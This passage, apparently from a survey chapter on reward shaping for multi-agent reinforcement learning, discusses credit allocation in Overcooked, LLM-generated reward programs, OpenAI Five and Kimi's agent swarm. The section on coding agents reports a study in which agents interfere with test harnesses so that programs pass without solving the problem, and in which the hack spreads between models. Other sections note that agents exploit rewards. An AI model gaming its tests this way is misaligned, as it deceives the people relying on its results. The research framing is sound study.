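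Teams trained on the task reward alone delivered nothing of value in either kitchen. In Foraging, they finished slightly ahead of teams with manual shaping (0.704 compared with 0.664), but the gap is small compared with the variation between seeds. Manual shaping helped Foraging teams learn faster and nearly doubled their average score over training. Foraging agents could already find the reward by chance without shaping, so shaping saved time but didn't improve the final result.

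The selected reward came first in all three tasks, but its lead is less certain in some comparisons. In Forced Coordination, the 95% interval for its gain over manual shaping runs from −8.8 to 50.3, so there may have been no gain. Its gain over the Eureka-style reward was 22.1, with an interval from 2.5 to 41.7. When Urgun and Gungor doubled the training, that gain shrank to 4.9 (168.0 against 163.1), and its interval included zero. The selected reward may mainly have helped teams learn sooner.

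Two of the searches differed only in whether the language model had the diagnostic, so comparing them shows its effect most clearly. The diagnostic made a difference of about 50 points in Forced Coordination but only about 8 in Asymmetric Advantages, because there the model without it identified the recipe problem and added suitable terms. The comparison with the Eureka-style search is less even in Forced Coordination because that search started from the manual reward, which already shared credit, while the other two started from the native shaping.

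### The same reward paid to a different cook

The manual and native rewards in Forced Coordination contain the same terms with the same values and differ only in who receives them, so comparing them also tests credit allocation. The team's return was 65.6 when the cooks shared the shaping, but 0.4, or one proper soup in about fifty episodes, when only the acting cook received it.

Urgun and Gungor repeated the test on the selected reward, which gives 4.5 to the cook beside the pots and 1.5 to the supplier each time the cook puts in an onion. The altered version gives the cook all 6. The return fell from about 68 to 0.4, and useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. A replay of all 120,000 steps from the final evaluations confirmed that the team's total shaping reward was the same in both versions.

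The supplier stops passing onions because passing them no longer earns it a short-term reward. It would still receive half of the reward of 20 for each proper soup, so helping would increase its long-run reward under both versions. But the pair must complete a long sequence of moves to get that reward, and it almost never did so within the training budget. The fault would not affect QMIX, which trains on the team's total reward.

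These results come from teams of two agents, with five seeds per condition. Urgun and Gungor ran each search only once, so a second search with the same tools might have found a better or worse reward. The experiments used one language model, and a person designed the diagnostics separately for Overcooked and Foraging. The search scored rewards on a single seed, which overstated the performance of those it selected. The winner scored 128.7 during the search and averaged 87.2 on new seeds. The drop in the credit test is the study's firmest finding because the test doesn't depend on the search and the drop appeared in every seed for both rewards.

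### Hacking that passes from one coding agent to another

In the kitchens, each team discovers an exploit through its own training. Teams of language models can also pick one up from another agent's work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write programs for competition problems. An automated test passes or fails each program, but the agents' own files run inside the test, so a program can interfere with the marking and pass without solving the problem.

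Hu and colleagues created the agents that start the spread by training small open-weight models, first on invented documents about the testing environment and then with reinforcement learning on 1,461 problems. The reward was mostly the test result, and the models learned to defeat the test in known ways. The later experiments used two of these models, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, as the sources.

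Hu and colleagues counted a program as a confirmed hack only if it contained a known bypass, passed the faulty test, and failed a stricter test that the bypasses could not affect. They checked 400 of these labels by hand and found them all correct.

They then put the sources in contact with fourteen other models without this training. In the simplest experiment, the other model received 3, 5 or 10 of a source's passing programs as examples and wrote a solution to a different problem. In another, it also received the test's error messages after a failure and could try again up to eight times. In a third, the two agents worked through twelve rounds of new problems and recorded their programs and test results in a shared memory. Each experiment used three seeds, and the first two used 163 problems that the sources had not trained on. The table gives the percentage of confirmed hacks for seven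 of the models with the Qwen model as the source. The first two columns show results with ten examples.

| Model | Examples only | Retries after failing | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 17.9 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 36.7 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 80.6 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 8.7 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 24.9 | 0.0 |
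| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The retry column includes only problems that the model failed on its first attempt, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. It does show that a model that didn't copy at first can do so after a failure, as GPT-5.5 did on a quarter of those problems. A model can also score low because it did not recognise the trick or could not carry it out.

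The Gemma model's programs spread the behaviour less than the Qwen model's. According to Hu and colleagues, this is because the Qwen model's hack resembled ordinary testing code that a colleague might reuse, while the Gemma model's hack looked unrelated to the problem. Sources trained only on the documents, or only with reinforcement learning, passed on almost none of the behaviour.

The behaviour could also persist beyond the model it came from. In chains of six models, each model learned only from the passing programs of the one before it. Genuine solutions usually diluted the hacks across the full set of problems, but on problems that a model solved at most half the time, hacks persisted in several chains and grew in some. Along one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, comments justifying the hack became more frequent and more persuasive. Qwen3-235B hacked in 87.1% of its programs when shown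 ten examples from the end of that chain, compared with 15.6% when shown ten from the original Gemma source.

A formula gives the condition for growth when hacks are still rare:

R = kθ₁/u₀.

*k* is the number of examples, θ₁ is the chance that a model hacks after seeing one hacked example, and u₀ is its chance of passing without a confirmed hack when it has seen no hacked examples. The share of hacks grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. With five examples and θ₁ = 0.1, a model that passes 80% of the time has R = 0.625, so the hacks die out. On harder problems, where it passes 25% of the time, R is 2 and the hacks spread. The result assumes that models never hack without seeing a hacked example and that their chances stay the same along the chain.

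Hacking also spread through written plans. When the Qwen source acted as planner and could revise its plan after each failure, Llama-3.3-70B produced a confirmed hack on 40.9% of problems, compared with none when the planner was untrained. Some models that assigned work to the team also chose the hacking source more often than its clean counterpart, because its record of passed tests looked good.

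Unlike a fault in a shaping term, this weakness was in the test that determined the main reward, so removing intermediate bonuses would not have fixed it. The fourteen models also received no reward or training during these experiments. A designer can correct the reward in Overcooked and train a new team, but retraining the agent that produced the copied programs and plans would leave them in circulation, and other agents could keep copying them.

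Hu and colleagues found that asking a coding model to check its own work reduced hacking for every model tested, but most still produced some hacks. Separate reviewers blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that a program had passed the faulty test. The experiments covered Python problems and three known bypasses, so they don't provide rates for other kinds of work.

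### Defences and their costs

A simple defence is to avoid shaping. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of how developers train language models, that every added reward term creates another way to exploit the reward, so sparse rewards are harder to hack. The argument has some merit, since cooks who get no bonus for picking up soup have no reason to collect worthless soup.

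But a reward that is hard to hack can also be impossible to learn from. In both kitchens, teams trained on the task reward alone scored 0. Dharna and colleagues describe the final goal of the dungeon game NetHack as easy to detect but so rarely reached that rewarding it alone teaches an agent nothing. Researchers therefore train agents on the game's score, but in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that sparse rewards give weak guidance and can reinforce right answers reached for wrong reasons.

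The number of terms is also a poor guide to the risk. The selected reward in Forced Coordination had more terms than the manual one, but teams trained with it delivered 0.17 invalid soups per episode, compared with 1.20 for the manual reward. The extra terms closed a loophole in the simpler reward. Sparse rewards can also have loopholes, as the coding test did. When researchers first trained SMAC teams without shaping, the teams learned to leave the area of the map where the agents controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in AI then took over the units and fought the battle for them.

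Sparse rewards make sense when a team already succeeds fairly often by chance, as in the small foraging task. A designer can check this with a short training run on the task reward alone. If the team never succeeds in that run, the designer needs another source of guidance and has to manage its risks.

Writing the guidance as a potential stops a team from gaining extra reward by repeating the same behavior. If the potential in SMAC were the negative of the enemies' total health and shields, a team would earn reward for damage and lose it again as the shields grew back. A potential of 5 for holding a soup would give the cook about 5 for picking it up and take 5 away on delivery, whether the soup was good or bad. The designer has to express the guidance as a function of the state and handle discounting and the end of the episode correctly.

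Even when the theorem holds, a potential can steer a team badly during training. The manual reward in Foraging had the form of a potential-based reward, a discounted difference in distance to the nearest food, but it encouraged agents to walk towards different items. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a supplier with no early reward will learn to help.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes a related problem in a single language model that receives an extra reward for varied answers. The extra reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the model may still learn to vary its answers at the expense of correctness, because on hard problems a varied answer is much easier to produce than a correct one. The paper proposes capping the extra reward and giving it only for correct answers.

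Both remedies have drawbacks in team tasks. Rewarding the cooks only after success would give them nothing until their first proper soup, and they most need guidance before then. A cap can break the cancellation that makes potentials safe. In the earlier example with states A and B, moving to B earned 9 and moving back gave a reward of −10. If the designer limits each shaping reward to between 0 and 5, the two moves earn 5 and 0, so agents can again gain reward by moving back and forth.

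Judging teams by task return is easy and catches any exploit that doesn't advance the task. But the score is available only after training, which took 409,600 steps per candidate in the Overcooked study, and it doesn't show why a team failed. Teams that made worthless soup and teams that made none both scored close to 0, and only a count of events distinguished them. Task return also doesn't catch exploits of a faulty task reward. In the SMAC case, the researchers saw rewards rising and thought training was going well until they watched the battles.

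A diagnostic that replays single steps can find a fault before any full training run and identify the reward term that causes it. However, someone has to label the worthless events first, so the diagnostic is unlikely to reveal an exploit that nobody has thought of. Its result is also a weak predictor of success. In Forced Coordination, a reward with both signs right scored 0, while one with a sign still slightly wrong scored 110.7. Comparing single steps would probably also miss the shield exploit, because damaging an enemy is a good move at almost any point in a battle. To catch it, a designer would have to replay the whole cycle of attacking, waiting and attacking again, and compare its reward with the reward for finishing the enemy off.

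## Experiments with reward code written by language models

In the Overcooked repair, a language model rewrote individual reward terms after a diagnostic had located the fault. In other systems, a model writes the whole shaped reward as a program that computes each agent's reward for the step from the state and the agents' actions. The designer then mainly supplies a task description and a measure of success.

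### Generating, training and revising

Most of these systems run the same loop:

1. The language model receives the task description and the environment's code, and writes several reward programs.
2. A fixed learning algorithm trains a new policy on each program.
3. The system scores every policy on the task itself, using a measure that the model cannot change.
4. The model receives the scores and some record of the training, and writes the next batch.

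The aim is to find the reward program R with the highest F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy the algorithm learns from R and F is that policy's score on the task. Evaluating one program takes a complete training run, so the compute a search needs depends largely on how many programs it tries.

The loop comes from work on single agents. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a compact Python description of a robot's surroundings and let people comment on videos of the trained robot. The resulting rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the feedback by recording the value of each reward term during training and sending these figures to the model along with the best program from the last batch. It trained up to 400 policies per task (five independent searches, each with five batches of 16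 programs), and its rewards beat human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks.

Feedback of this kind can fail to show what goes wrong in a team. A curve may show that the reward for filling pots stays low, but not that one cook is blocking the other's path. Urgun argues that coordination failures go undiagnosed if they don't appear in the statistics that a method's designer chose in advance.

### One program for a family of scenarios

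GARDEN, which Urgun released in October 2026, lets the model choose its own evidence and tests whether one reward can serve several related scenarios. The scenarios come from two families, kitchens in Overcooked and battles in SMAX. In each family, the model worked with three development scenarios, and Urgun withheld two others.

The generated program replaces the built-in shaping, gives each agent its own reward, and can keep a small memory during an episode. Urgun multiplied the program's output by 0.1 in the kitchens and 0.01 in the battles before adding it to the task reward. The program does not have to be potential-based, so the task return is the only evidence for it.

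GPT-6.1 Sol wrote six candidate programs for each family, two in each of three generations. It developed each one in a separate session, with access to all programs and results from earlier generations but not to the other candidate in the same generation. It could read the source code, recorded games and saved networks, write its own analysis scripts, and request up to two trial training runs, each of about five million steps on one development scenario. The system then assessed each final program by training a team with it on each of the three development scenarios. A family could therefore need up to 30 training runs (12 trials and 18 assessments), or about 150 million steps, before the first test on a withheld scenario.

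A formula then chose the winner:

S(R) = the average over development scenarios of [J(R) − J_native] / max(|J_native|, 1),

where J is the mean task return. If a kitchen's return rises from 100 to 150, the scenario contributes 0.5 to the average. If a win rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, it contributes 0.4, because the divisor cannot be less than 1. Neither the model's opinion nor any result from the withheld scenarios affects the choice.

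Urgun froze the winning program and used it to train new teams from scratch on the withheld scenarios, with MAPPO and ten seeds. The test therefore measured whether the reward transfers rather than a trained policy.

In the kitchens, the task return was higher than under native shaping, by 58.2% in Forced Coordination and by 52.5% in Counter Circuit, where the cooks work around a central counter. Urgun gives only percentages, so we can't tell how many more dishes the cooks delivered. A gain of 58.2% could mean a rise from 20 to 32 or from 200 to 316.

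In the battles, Urgun also ran two simpler searches with the same numbers of candidates and trial runs. One gave the model standard reports on training and all earlier designs. The other followed Eureka and had the model refine the previous generation's best program using figures for each reward term. The model could not write its own analyses in either search.

| | Ten marines against eleven | Ten random units a side | Model calls | Input tokens |
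|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native shaping | 27.3% | 74.6% | – | – |
| Eureka-style search | 87.6% | 70.8% | 18 | 3.3 million |
| Standard reports | 91.2% | 77.1% | 18 | 3.5 million |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 155 | 15.0 million |

Against the larger team of marines, the Eureka-style reward improved results by 60 points and GARDEN by 69, so most of the gain there came from replacing a weak default with almost any reward that had survived a search. The random battles separate the methods better. The Eureka-style reward did worse there than native shaping, so a program chosen as the best of six on three battles may not beat the default in another.

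### What the model learned from recorded games

Urgun describes two revisions from the development stage. For a kitchen called Bottleneck, the model wrote a script to analyse eight recorded episodes of a team trained with native shaping. The second pot had stayed empty for all 400 steps of every episode. The model then wrote a reward that accounted for how much soup was needed, measured routes around walls, and shared part of the credit for production between the cooks. The new team used both pots and made twelve deliveries per episode in the recorded games, up from nine. In a separate evaluation, its task return was 33.5% higher.

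The second case was a battle of five marines against six. A team trained on the model's first draft of the reward code won 22 of 256 evaluation battles. The model reviewed records of the fighting and of missed chances to fire, and removed the penalties concerning each marine's own survival. It kept a shared term for preserving the team and revised the terms for attacking, evading and ending the battle. With the same seed and amount of training, a team trained on the new draft won 238 of 256.

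A marine with a personal penalty for dying has a reason to stay out of range while its teammates fight, so the change in who was penalized for a loss may have made the difference. But the model changed several terms at once, and each draft trained only one team. A version that removed only the individual penalties would have tested this explanation. Neither draft was the program that Urgun finally selected.

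### How far GARDEN's comparison goes

Urgun ran each search once, so the ten seeds show how much training varies under one chosen reward, but not how much the chosen reward would vary between searches. GARDEN's average lead of 5.7 points over the search with standard reports could shrink or reverse if both searches were repeated.

Besides using different evidence, GARDEN made more than eight times as many model calls as either control and used over four times as many input tokens. Its lead may come from the recorded games, from more reasoning, or from both, and Urgun acknowledges that the experiment does not separate these factors.

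Two other details affect the comparison with native shaping. One of the withheld battles had already appeared in Urgun's pilot runs, so the researcher knew it, although the model's search had not used it. The gains in the kitchens were measured against constant native shaping, and a default that fades out during training might have done better or worse.

The native rewards also did not come from a search, though a person with 30 training runs could have adjusted the default terms. The experiment shows that an automated search can improve considerably on the rewards that come with these environments, but it did not compare the search with an expert who had the same computing budget.

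### Searching the full record

Li, Tan and Wang (2026) introduced ARBO, the method most similar to GARDEN, in *Beyond Scripted Search*. They found that typical searches leave much of the information they produce unused. In a search that arranged its candidates in a tree, 77% of 684 programs across seven tasks neither improved on the best score so far nor appeared in a later prompt. ARBO keeps every program, score, training curve and error message in files that the model can search. The model also keeps notes on its diagnoses, and a fixed schedule determines when it refines the best program and when it starts afresh.

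Each method could try 128 reward programs on each of ten tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands. ARBO's best rewards gave an average success rate of 91.8%, compared with 79.2% for Eureka and 1.4% for a reward given only on success. These are the best scores from searches with a single training seed, so they probably overstate how well the selected rewards work, as the search scores did in the Overcooked repair.

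The test with several learners was less encouraging. It used a traffic simulator with road networks of one to sixteen signals. Each intersection had its own learner, which received only its own part of the reward and could not communicate with the others. All the search methods ended at nearly the same average delay, and ARBO's improvement was 0.95 times the average improvement of the others. Li and colleagues point out that traffic delay gives feedback on every step, which leaves less for a better search method to add. Their results are good evidence for keeping the full record in difficult control tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps teams.

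ARBO used about 177,000 input tokens per program on the hand tasks, compared with about 4,000 for Eureka. The extra tokens may still be worthwhile, since training a policy on one program took between 23 minutes and more than two hours on average, depending on the task.

### Robots and platoons

Some systems built for particular machines use the language model to generate more than rewards. In *LAMARL* (2025), Zhu, Zhou and colleagues use one to generate both rewards and prior policies for cooperating robots. A prior policy suggests actions directly, so it can encode knowledge that is awkward to express as a reward. However, if a team with both learns faster than a team with neither, the difference does not show what the reward contributed.

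Wei, Yi and colleagues (July 2026) automated reward design for vehicle platoons, groups of vehicles that coordinate their driving. According to Urgun, their model works from a fixed set of questions about the environment's code and from curves of the reward and the objective. This gives the people who write the questions more influence over what the model analyzes than they have in GARDEN.

### Milestones instead of rewards

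In LEMAE, the 2024 method from Qu and colleagues that did well on sparse SMAC maps, the language model writes short functions rather than a full reward program. Each function checks whether the team has reached a milestone, which Qu and colleagues call a key state. The method needs only the task description and the format of the state, and usually no more than three model calls per task.

After each episode, a program splits the recording at the milestones the team reached. The reward for each step is how much it reduced the distance to the next milestone. This distance includes only the parts of the state that the milestone function uses, and the whole team shares the reward.

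Checking for a milestone can be easier than rewarding progress towards it. In one task, two agents must get through a door that opens only while one of them stands on a hidden switch. The language model isn't given the switches' locations, so it cannot write a reward for approaching them, but it can write a check for whether the door is open. A one-round version of Eureka with the same information worked on a simpler box-pushing task but failed on this one. LEMAE first succeeded after about 153,000 steps, compared with 2.1 million for CMAE, the exploration method described earlier.

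Qu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of milestones with an agent that must walk N cells to the right and steps right with probability p, otherwise left. On average it needs N/(2p − 1) steps, or 50 if N = 10 and p = 0.6. If every cell is a milestone and the agent, once it has reached one, always steps right in the cells behind it, the first cell still takes 1/(2p − 1) = 5 steps on average, but each of the other nine takes only 2/p − 1, or about 2.3, for a total of 26. The calculation shows why milestones can help, but it doesn't predict the size of the gain because it assumes that the agent learns each completed stretch perfectly and at once.

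Another experiment deliberately corrupted the model's milestones. On the SMAC map 3s_vs_5z, removing half of the milestones at random reduced the win rate from 83% to 57%, and adding as many false milestones as real ones reduced it to 66%. On an easier map, removing half of them made almost no difference (98% compared with 97%). The quality of the milestones clearly mattered on the harder map, whereas most studies of generated rewards cannot show that the content of their programs matters.

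### Potentials from pictures of the game

Another approach turns a sentence into a potential function. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a picture drawn from the state of a simulated football match with a sentence about good play, such as "the blue team is performing a coordinated attack". CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, converts the picture and the sentence into two lists of numbers. The potential is the cosine of the angle between these lists, which is higher when the picture and the sentence match better. Every 50 rounds of training, a second model processes a replay and picks the next sentence from a list of seven.

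The potential is zero at the end of each episode, as the theorem requires. In full matches with eleven players a side, where only goals earned a task reward, teams trained this way ended with higher win rates than teams using three standard algorithms. They also beat a team whose potential, based on data from the 2018 World Cup, rated each zone of the pitch by the chance that possession there would lead to a goal. The lead was larger against the stronger opponent.

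The World Cup comparison is slightly uneven. In the football study, Ma and colleagues tried three weights for the picture-based reward and kept the best, 0.5, but they describe no similar search for the World Cup potential's weight of 0.02. Their additional tests on a shorter counterattack drill used only one random seed.

At a weight of 1, the picture-based reward led to a low win rate, even though the weight of a potential-based reward cannot change which policies are best. The choice of sentence also affected what the team learned in the time available. The team took many shots with a fixed sentence about attacking and made many passes with one about dribbling.

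### Adjusting terms that people wrote

*LLM-ALSO* (Wu, Zheng and Xiong, 2026) gives language models the least freedom. Wu, Zheng and Xiong define six components of a potential for Level-Based Foraging: progress in collecting food, approaching it, exploring the grid, readiness to load together, dividing the items among agents, and stable behaviour late in training. One language model identifies what the team is doing badly, and another chooses the weights of the components and the overall strength of the shaping.

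The system can revise these choices twice during training. Each time, it copies the current team and trains the copies briefly with up to six new settings. Another copy keeps the current setting as a control. A new setting is adopted only if its copy does clearly better than the control. In one run, the best new setting scored 0.383 against 0.216 for the control at the first checkpoint, so the system adopted it. At the second checkpoint, the scores were 0.767 and 0.765, so it made no change.

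The table shows task returns for two of the harder settings. The first number is the average over training and the second is the highest value reached.

| Reward | MAPPO, three agents and four items, 15 by 15 grid | QMIX, two agents and one item, 10 by 10 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.23 / 0.85 |
| Weights fixed by people | 0.55 / 0.84 | 0.20 / 0.76 |
| Weights chosen once by a model | 0.58 / 0.85 | 0.25 / 0.83 |
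| LLM-ALSO | 0.72 / 0.98 | 0.32 / 0.95 |

The two middle rows use the same components, so they compare the model's judgment with a person's, and the differences are small. The revisions during training made a larger difference but also used more experience. In the QMIX setting, the team trained on the task reward had 2.05 million steps, while LLM-ALSO's diagnostic run, initial search and trial branches could use about 11 million.

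LLM-ALSO's reported results also cover only the winning copies. Keeping the luckiest of several copies can raise a score even if the new weights have no effect. A further test helps separate luck from the effect of the weights. With the same branching but a single model in both roles, the QMIX team reached an average return of 0.26 and a high of 0.94. Compared with choosing weights once, branching raised the highest return but barely changed the average, which improved only with two models. Wu and colleagues do not state how many seeds they used, so it is hard to judge how reliable a difference this size is.

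### Whose knowledge the reward contains

The model supplies very different amounts of knowledge in these systems.

| System | What people supplied | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GARDEN | environment code, including the native shaping; the selection rule | the whole reward program |
| ARBO | environment code, task description, search schedule | the whole reward program |
| LEMAE | task description, format of the state, the distance reward | the milestones |
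| Picture-based potentials | seven sentences and a way of drawing the pitch | the match between picture and sentence, and the choice of sentence |
| LLM-ALSO | six components of a potential | their weights and overall strength |

A program written entirely by the model can still contain other people's knowledge. In GARDEN, the model could read the native shaping, although its programs could not call it, so some of the reward may be the environment designers' own ideas with better weights or a better division of credit. Eureka removes the existing reward from the code before the model reads it, which makes its comparison with human-written rewards cleaner. Recorded games and trial runs are another source of knowledge. The model learned about the empty pot from watching a team cook, as a human designer might.

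The benchmark may also have been in the model's training data. In *Eureka*, Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4's training data probably contained little about their tasks, because it ended in September 2021 and both benchmarks came out around or after then. That argument doesn't apply to the team experiments, because the Overcooked benchmark and SMAC both date from 2019. Urgun kept the files of the withheld scenarios away from GPT-6.1 Sol, but Forced Coordination, Counter Circuit and the battle of ten marines against eleven are standard scenarios that may already have been in its training data. LEMAE's prompt for SMAC even names StarCraft II in its first sentence.

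A language model's familiarity with the tested task matters for predicting how well it would do on a task that nobody has written about, such as one that depends on the layout and rules of a particular warehouse. Familiarity would not make the measured win rates wrong, since new teams still had to learn from the rewards.

Qu and colleagues tested this with a new task, *River*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, must cross a field divided by two rivers. Alice is afraid of water and can cross only while Bob stands in the river as a bridge. LEMAE did better than the other methods here too, so its success does not depend entirely on recalling a known benchmark. But this is one small task, and older tasks with doors and switches also require one agent to hold a position so the other can pass. A harder test would change one rule of a famous game. For example, if soup in Overcooked required two onions instead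 of three, the reward program would show whether the model had followed the code or the recipe it already knew.

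## Reports from large training runs and products

The results so far come mostly from small teams that researchers could train many times. The developers of large systems usually train one team, or a few, at great cost and then publish an account of how they did it. These accounts often describe failures along the way, but they seldom include a control team trained the same way without the extra rewards. Developers also have more reason to write about a reward that worked than about one they dropped.

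### OpenAI Five's reward table

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes defend their bases, and a team wins by destroying the other's main building, the ancient. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the training of OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning world champions two games to none in April 2019. Five copies of one network controlled the heroes and learned with PPO over ten months, mostly by playing against themselves. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps, so a reward given only for winning is very sparse.

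The developers wrote a table of rewards at the start of the project, using what they knew about the game. These are some of the final values:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Reducing the enemy ancient from full health to zero | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | every hero on the team |
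| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero that gains it |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | the hero that gains it |
| Recovering from no health to full health | 2 | the hero that recovers |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero that kills |
| Dying | −1 | the hero that dies |

A kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which are rewarded, so the penalty for a kill only reduces the total reward. Early in a game, a hero that gains about 830 gold earns a reward of 5, as much as the table gives it for winning.

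Berner and colleagues modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but note that its guarantees do not apply. One reason is that a hero earns a reward for gaining gold but doesn't give it back when the gold is spent or lost, so the reward is an event bonus.

*Dota Reward Function* (dfarhi, 2018), posted during the project, gives an earlier version of the table with many of the same values, including 6 for a barracks and a total of 10 for destroying the ancient and winning. The developers report that their first choice of what to reward worked fairly well, but they don't report a full-scale comparison with any other choice.

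Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so most of the reward would naturally come late. To keep the opening important, Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After 45 minutes, these rewards are worth about a tenth of their original value.

They also subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward. If both teams avoid each other and gather gold at the same rate, this makes each team's average reward zero. Without the subtraction, all ten heroes would receive steady rewards while neither team tried to win. As dfarhi notes, the subtraction also rewards defending, because a team that saves its tower avoids the loss of reward that would have followed. Unlike a difference reward, this method compares a hero with its opponents.

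### Team spirit

The table gives many rewards to a single hero, which can encourage selfish play. OpenAI controlled this with a setting called team spirit, τ. If ρᵢ is hero *i*'s own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns 1 and its four teammates earn nothing:

| Team spirit | The hero that earned it | Each teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
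| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The team's total is 1 in every row, so the setting changes only how credit is divided among the agents. The developers raised the setting during training. OpenAI (2018) gave the range as 0 to 1 in its first post about the team, dfarhi gave 0.2 to 0.97 a few weeks later, and Berner and colleagues gave 0.3 to 1 for the whole project.

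Berner and colleagues tested different values of team spirit in runs of about a week, using batches an eighth as large as in their later full-scale run. They measured skill with TrueSkill, on a scale where a team that acts at random scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. Teams with a team spirit of 0 learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, but those with 0.5 were ahead by 150. The researchers expected a value of 1 to be best later in training, but these runs ended too early to test that.

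The result seems to conflict with the Forced Coordination kitchen, where the cooks delivered almost nothing when all the shaping reward went to the cook who acted. The results probably differ because each Dota hero can collect gold and experience alone and learn the basic skills that way, whereas the cook with the onions could earn hardly any reward alone.

A second full-scale run, called Rerun, used the final version of the game and the code from the start. After two months it won over 98% of games against the finished OpenAI Five. Its team spirit had risen only to 0.8 by then, so complete reward sharing was not necessary to reach that level of play.

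Rerun also had trouble with one item, the Divine Rapier, which drops when its owner dies and can be picked up by either team. The agents' skill declined once they began to use it and started rising again after the developers banned it. In the original run, the item became available only after team spirit reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that with less reward sharing, an item that moves between heroes makes each hero's return too variable to predict.

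### Training on wins and losses alone

OpenAI twice tried removing the shaping. The first test used an earlier program that played one against one, so it isn't direct evidence about teams. With a reward only for winning or losing, the program learned about ten times more slowly and reached a TrueSkill of 70, compared with 90 for the best version trained with shaping.

The second test used full teams in a small-scale run. The team trained only on game results reached a rating of 155, far above the rating of about 100 for a program with hand-written rules. It needed much more experience to reach that level than a team trained with shaped rewards. Its openings were weak, but it had learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game.

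The teams in this comparison also had different time horizons. The shaped team's was 180 seconds, which shrinks a reward 45 minutes away to about 0.0000003 of its value. The team trained only on the result would have learned nothing about the opening with that setting, so Berner and colleagues gave it a horizon of one hour, at which the same reward keeps about 47% of its value. The change was sensible, but a longer horizon also makes returns noisier, which may explain some of the slowdown.

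These results fit the controlled experiments fairly well. Shaping saved a great deal of training, and competition supplied a usable sparse reward, as it did for the racing drones. Berner and colleagues call the extra rewards important for successful training, but their evidence supports this only for learning speed. Nobody trained a team on wins and losses alone for ten months, so we don't know whether it would have stopped at a lower level, caught up, or found better strategies that the extra rewards discouraged.

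Developers' confidence in a reward is weak evidence that it helps. At one stage the heroes had begun to move as a group of five in one of the map's three lanes, which earned more at first but gave up the resources of the other two. To prevent this, the developers assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving, by 0.15 per second in the final table. A later test with the assignments switched off showed that they had provided little benefit.

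The other finding came from an accident during debugging. Setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero let it win about 55% of games against the unmodified version, but its shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues believe training had not produced this improvement because the gain in shaped reward was so small.

### Kimi's agent swarm

In 2026, Moonshot AI used shaped rewards to train a language model to manage other language models. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). One model, the orchestrator, receives a task such as a large web search. At each stage, it can use a tool itself or create a group of sub-agents, give each a subtask and wait for their results. Kimi's announcement of the model gives a limit of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls.

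Training updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers as observations, like the results of a web search. The Kimi Team chose this design because whether the final answer is right doesn't show how well each sub-agent did. The design also removes one of the difficulties from the first section, since teammates that aren't learning don't keep changing the problem, although the team did switch from smaller sub-agents to larger ones during training to save computation. In terms of learning, the swarm is therefore closer to one agent with many assistants than to the two warehouse robots.

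For a task x and a solution y, the orchestrator's reward is

r(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y).

- r_perf measures the success and quality of the solution, and is the task reward.
- r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents.
- r_finish rewards it for the share of subtasks that sub-agents complete.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so at the end only the task reward remains.

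The reward for creating sub-agents addresses a failure that the Kimi Team call serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself, one step at a time. Working alone resembles the safe branch in Devlin and Kudenko's coordination game. An orchestrator that divides work badly probably gets worse results than one that works alone, so it may stop delegating before it learns to do it well.

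But the orchestrator can hack a reward for creating sub-agents by starting many of them without dividing the task usefully, which the Kimi Team call spurious parallelism. The reward for finished subtasks is meant to prevent this. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, both weights are 0.2, r_parallel is 1 for a group of ten sub-agents and 0 for none, and r_perf is the chance of success.

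| What the orchestrator does | Chance of success | Reward with r_parallel only | Reward with both bonuses | Reward after both fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Creates ten sub-agents with pointless tasks, none finished | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
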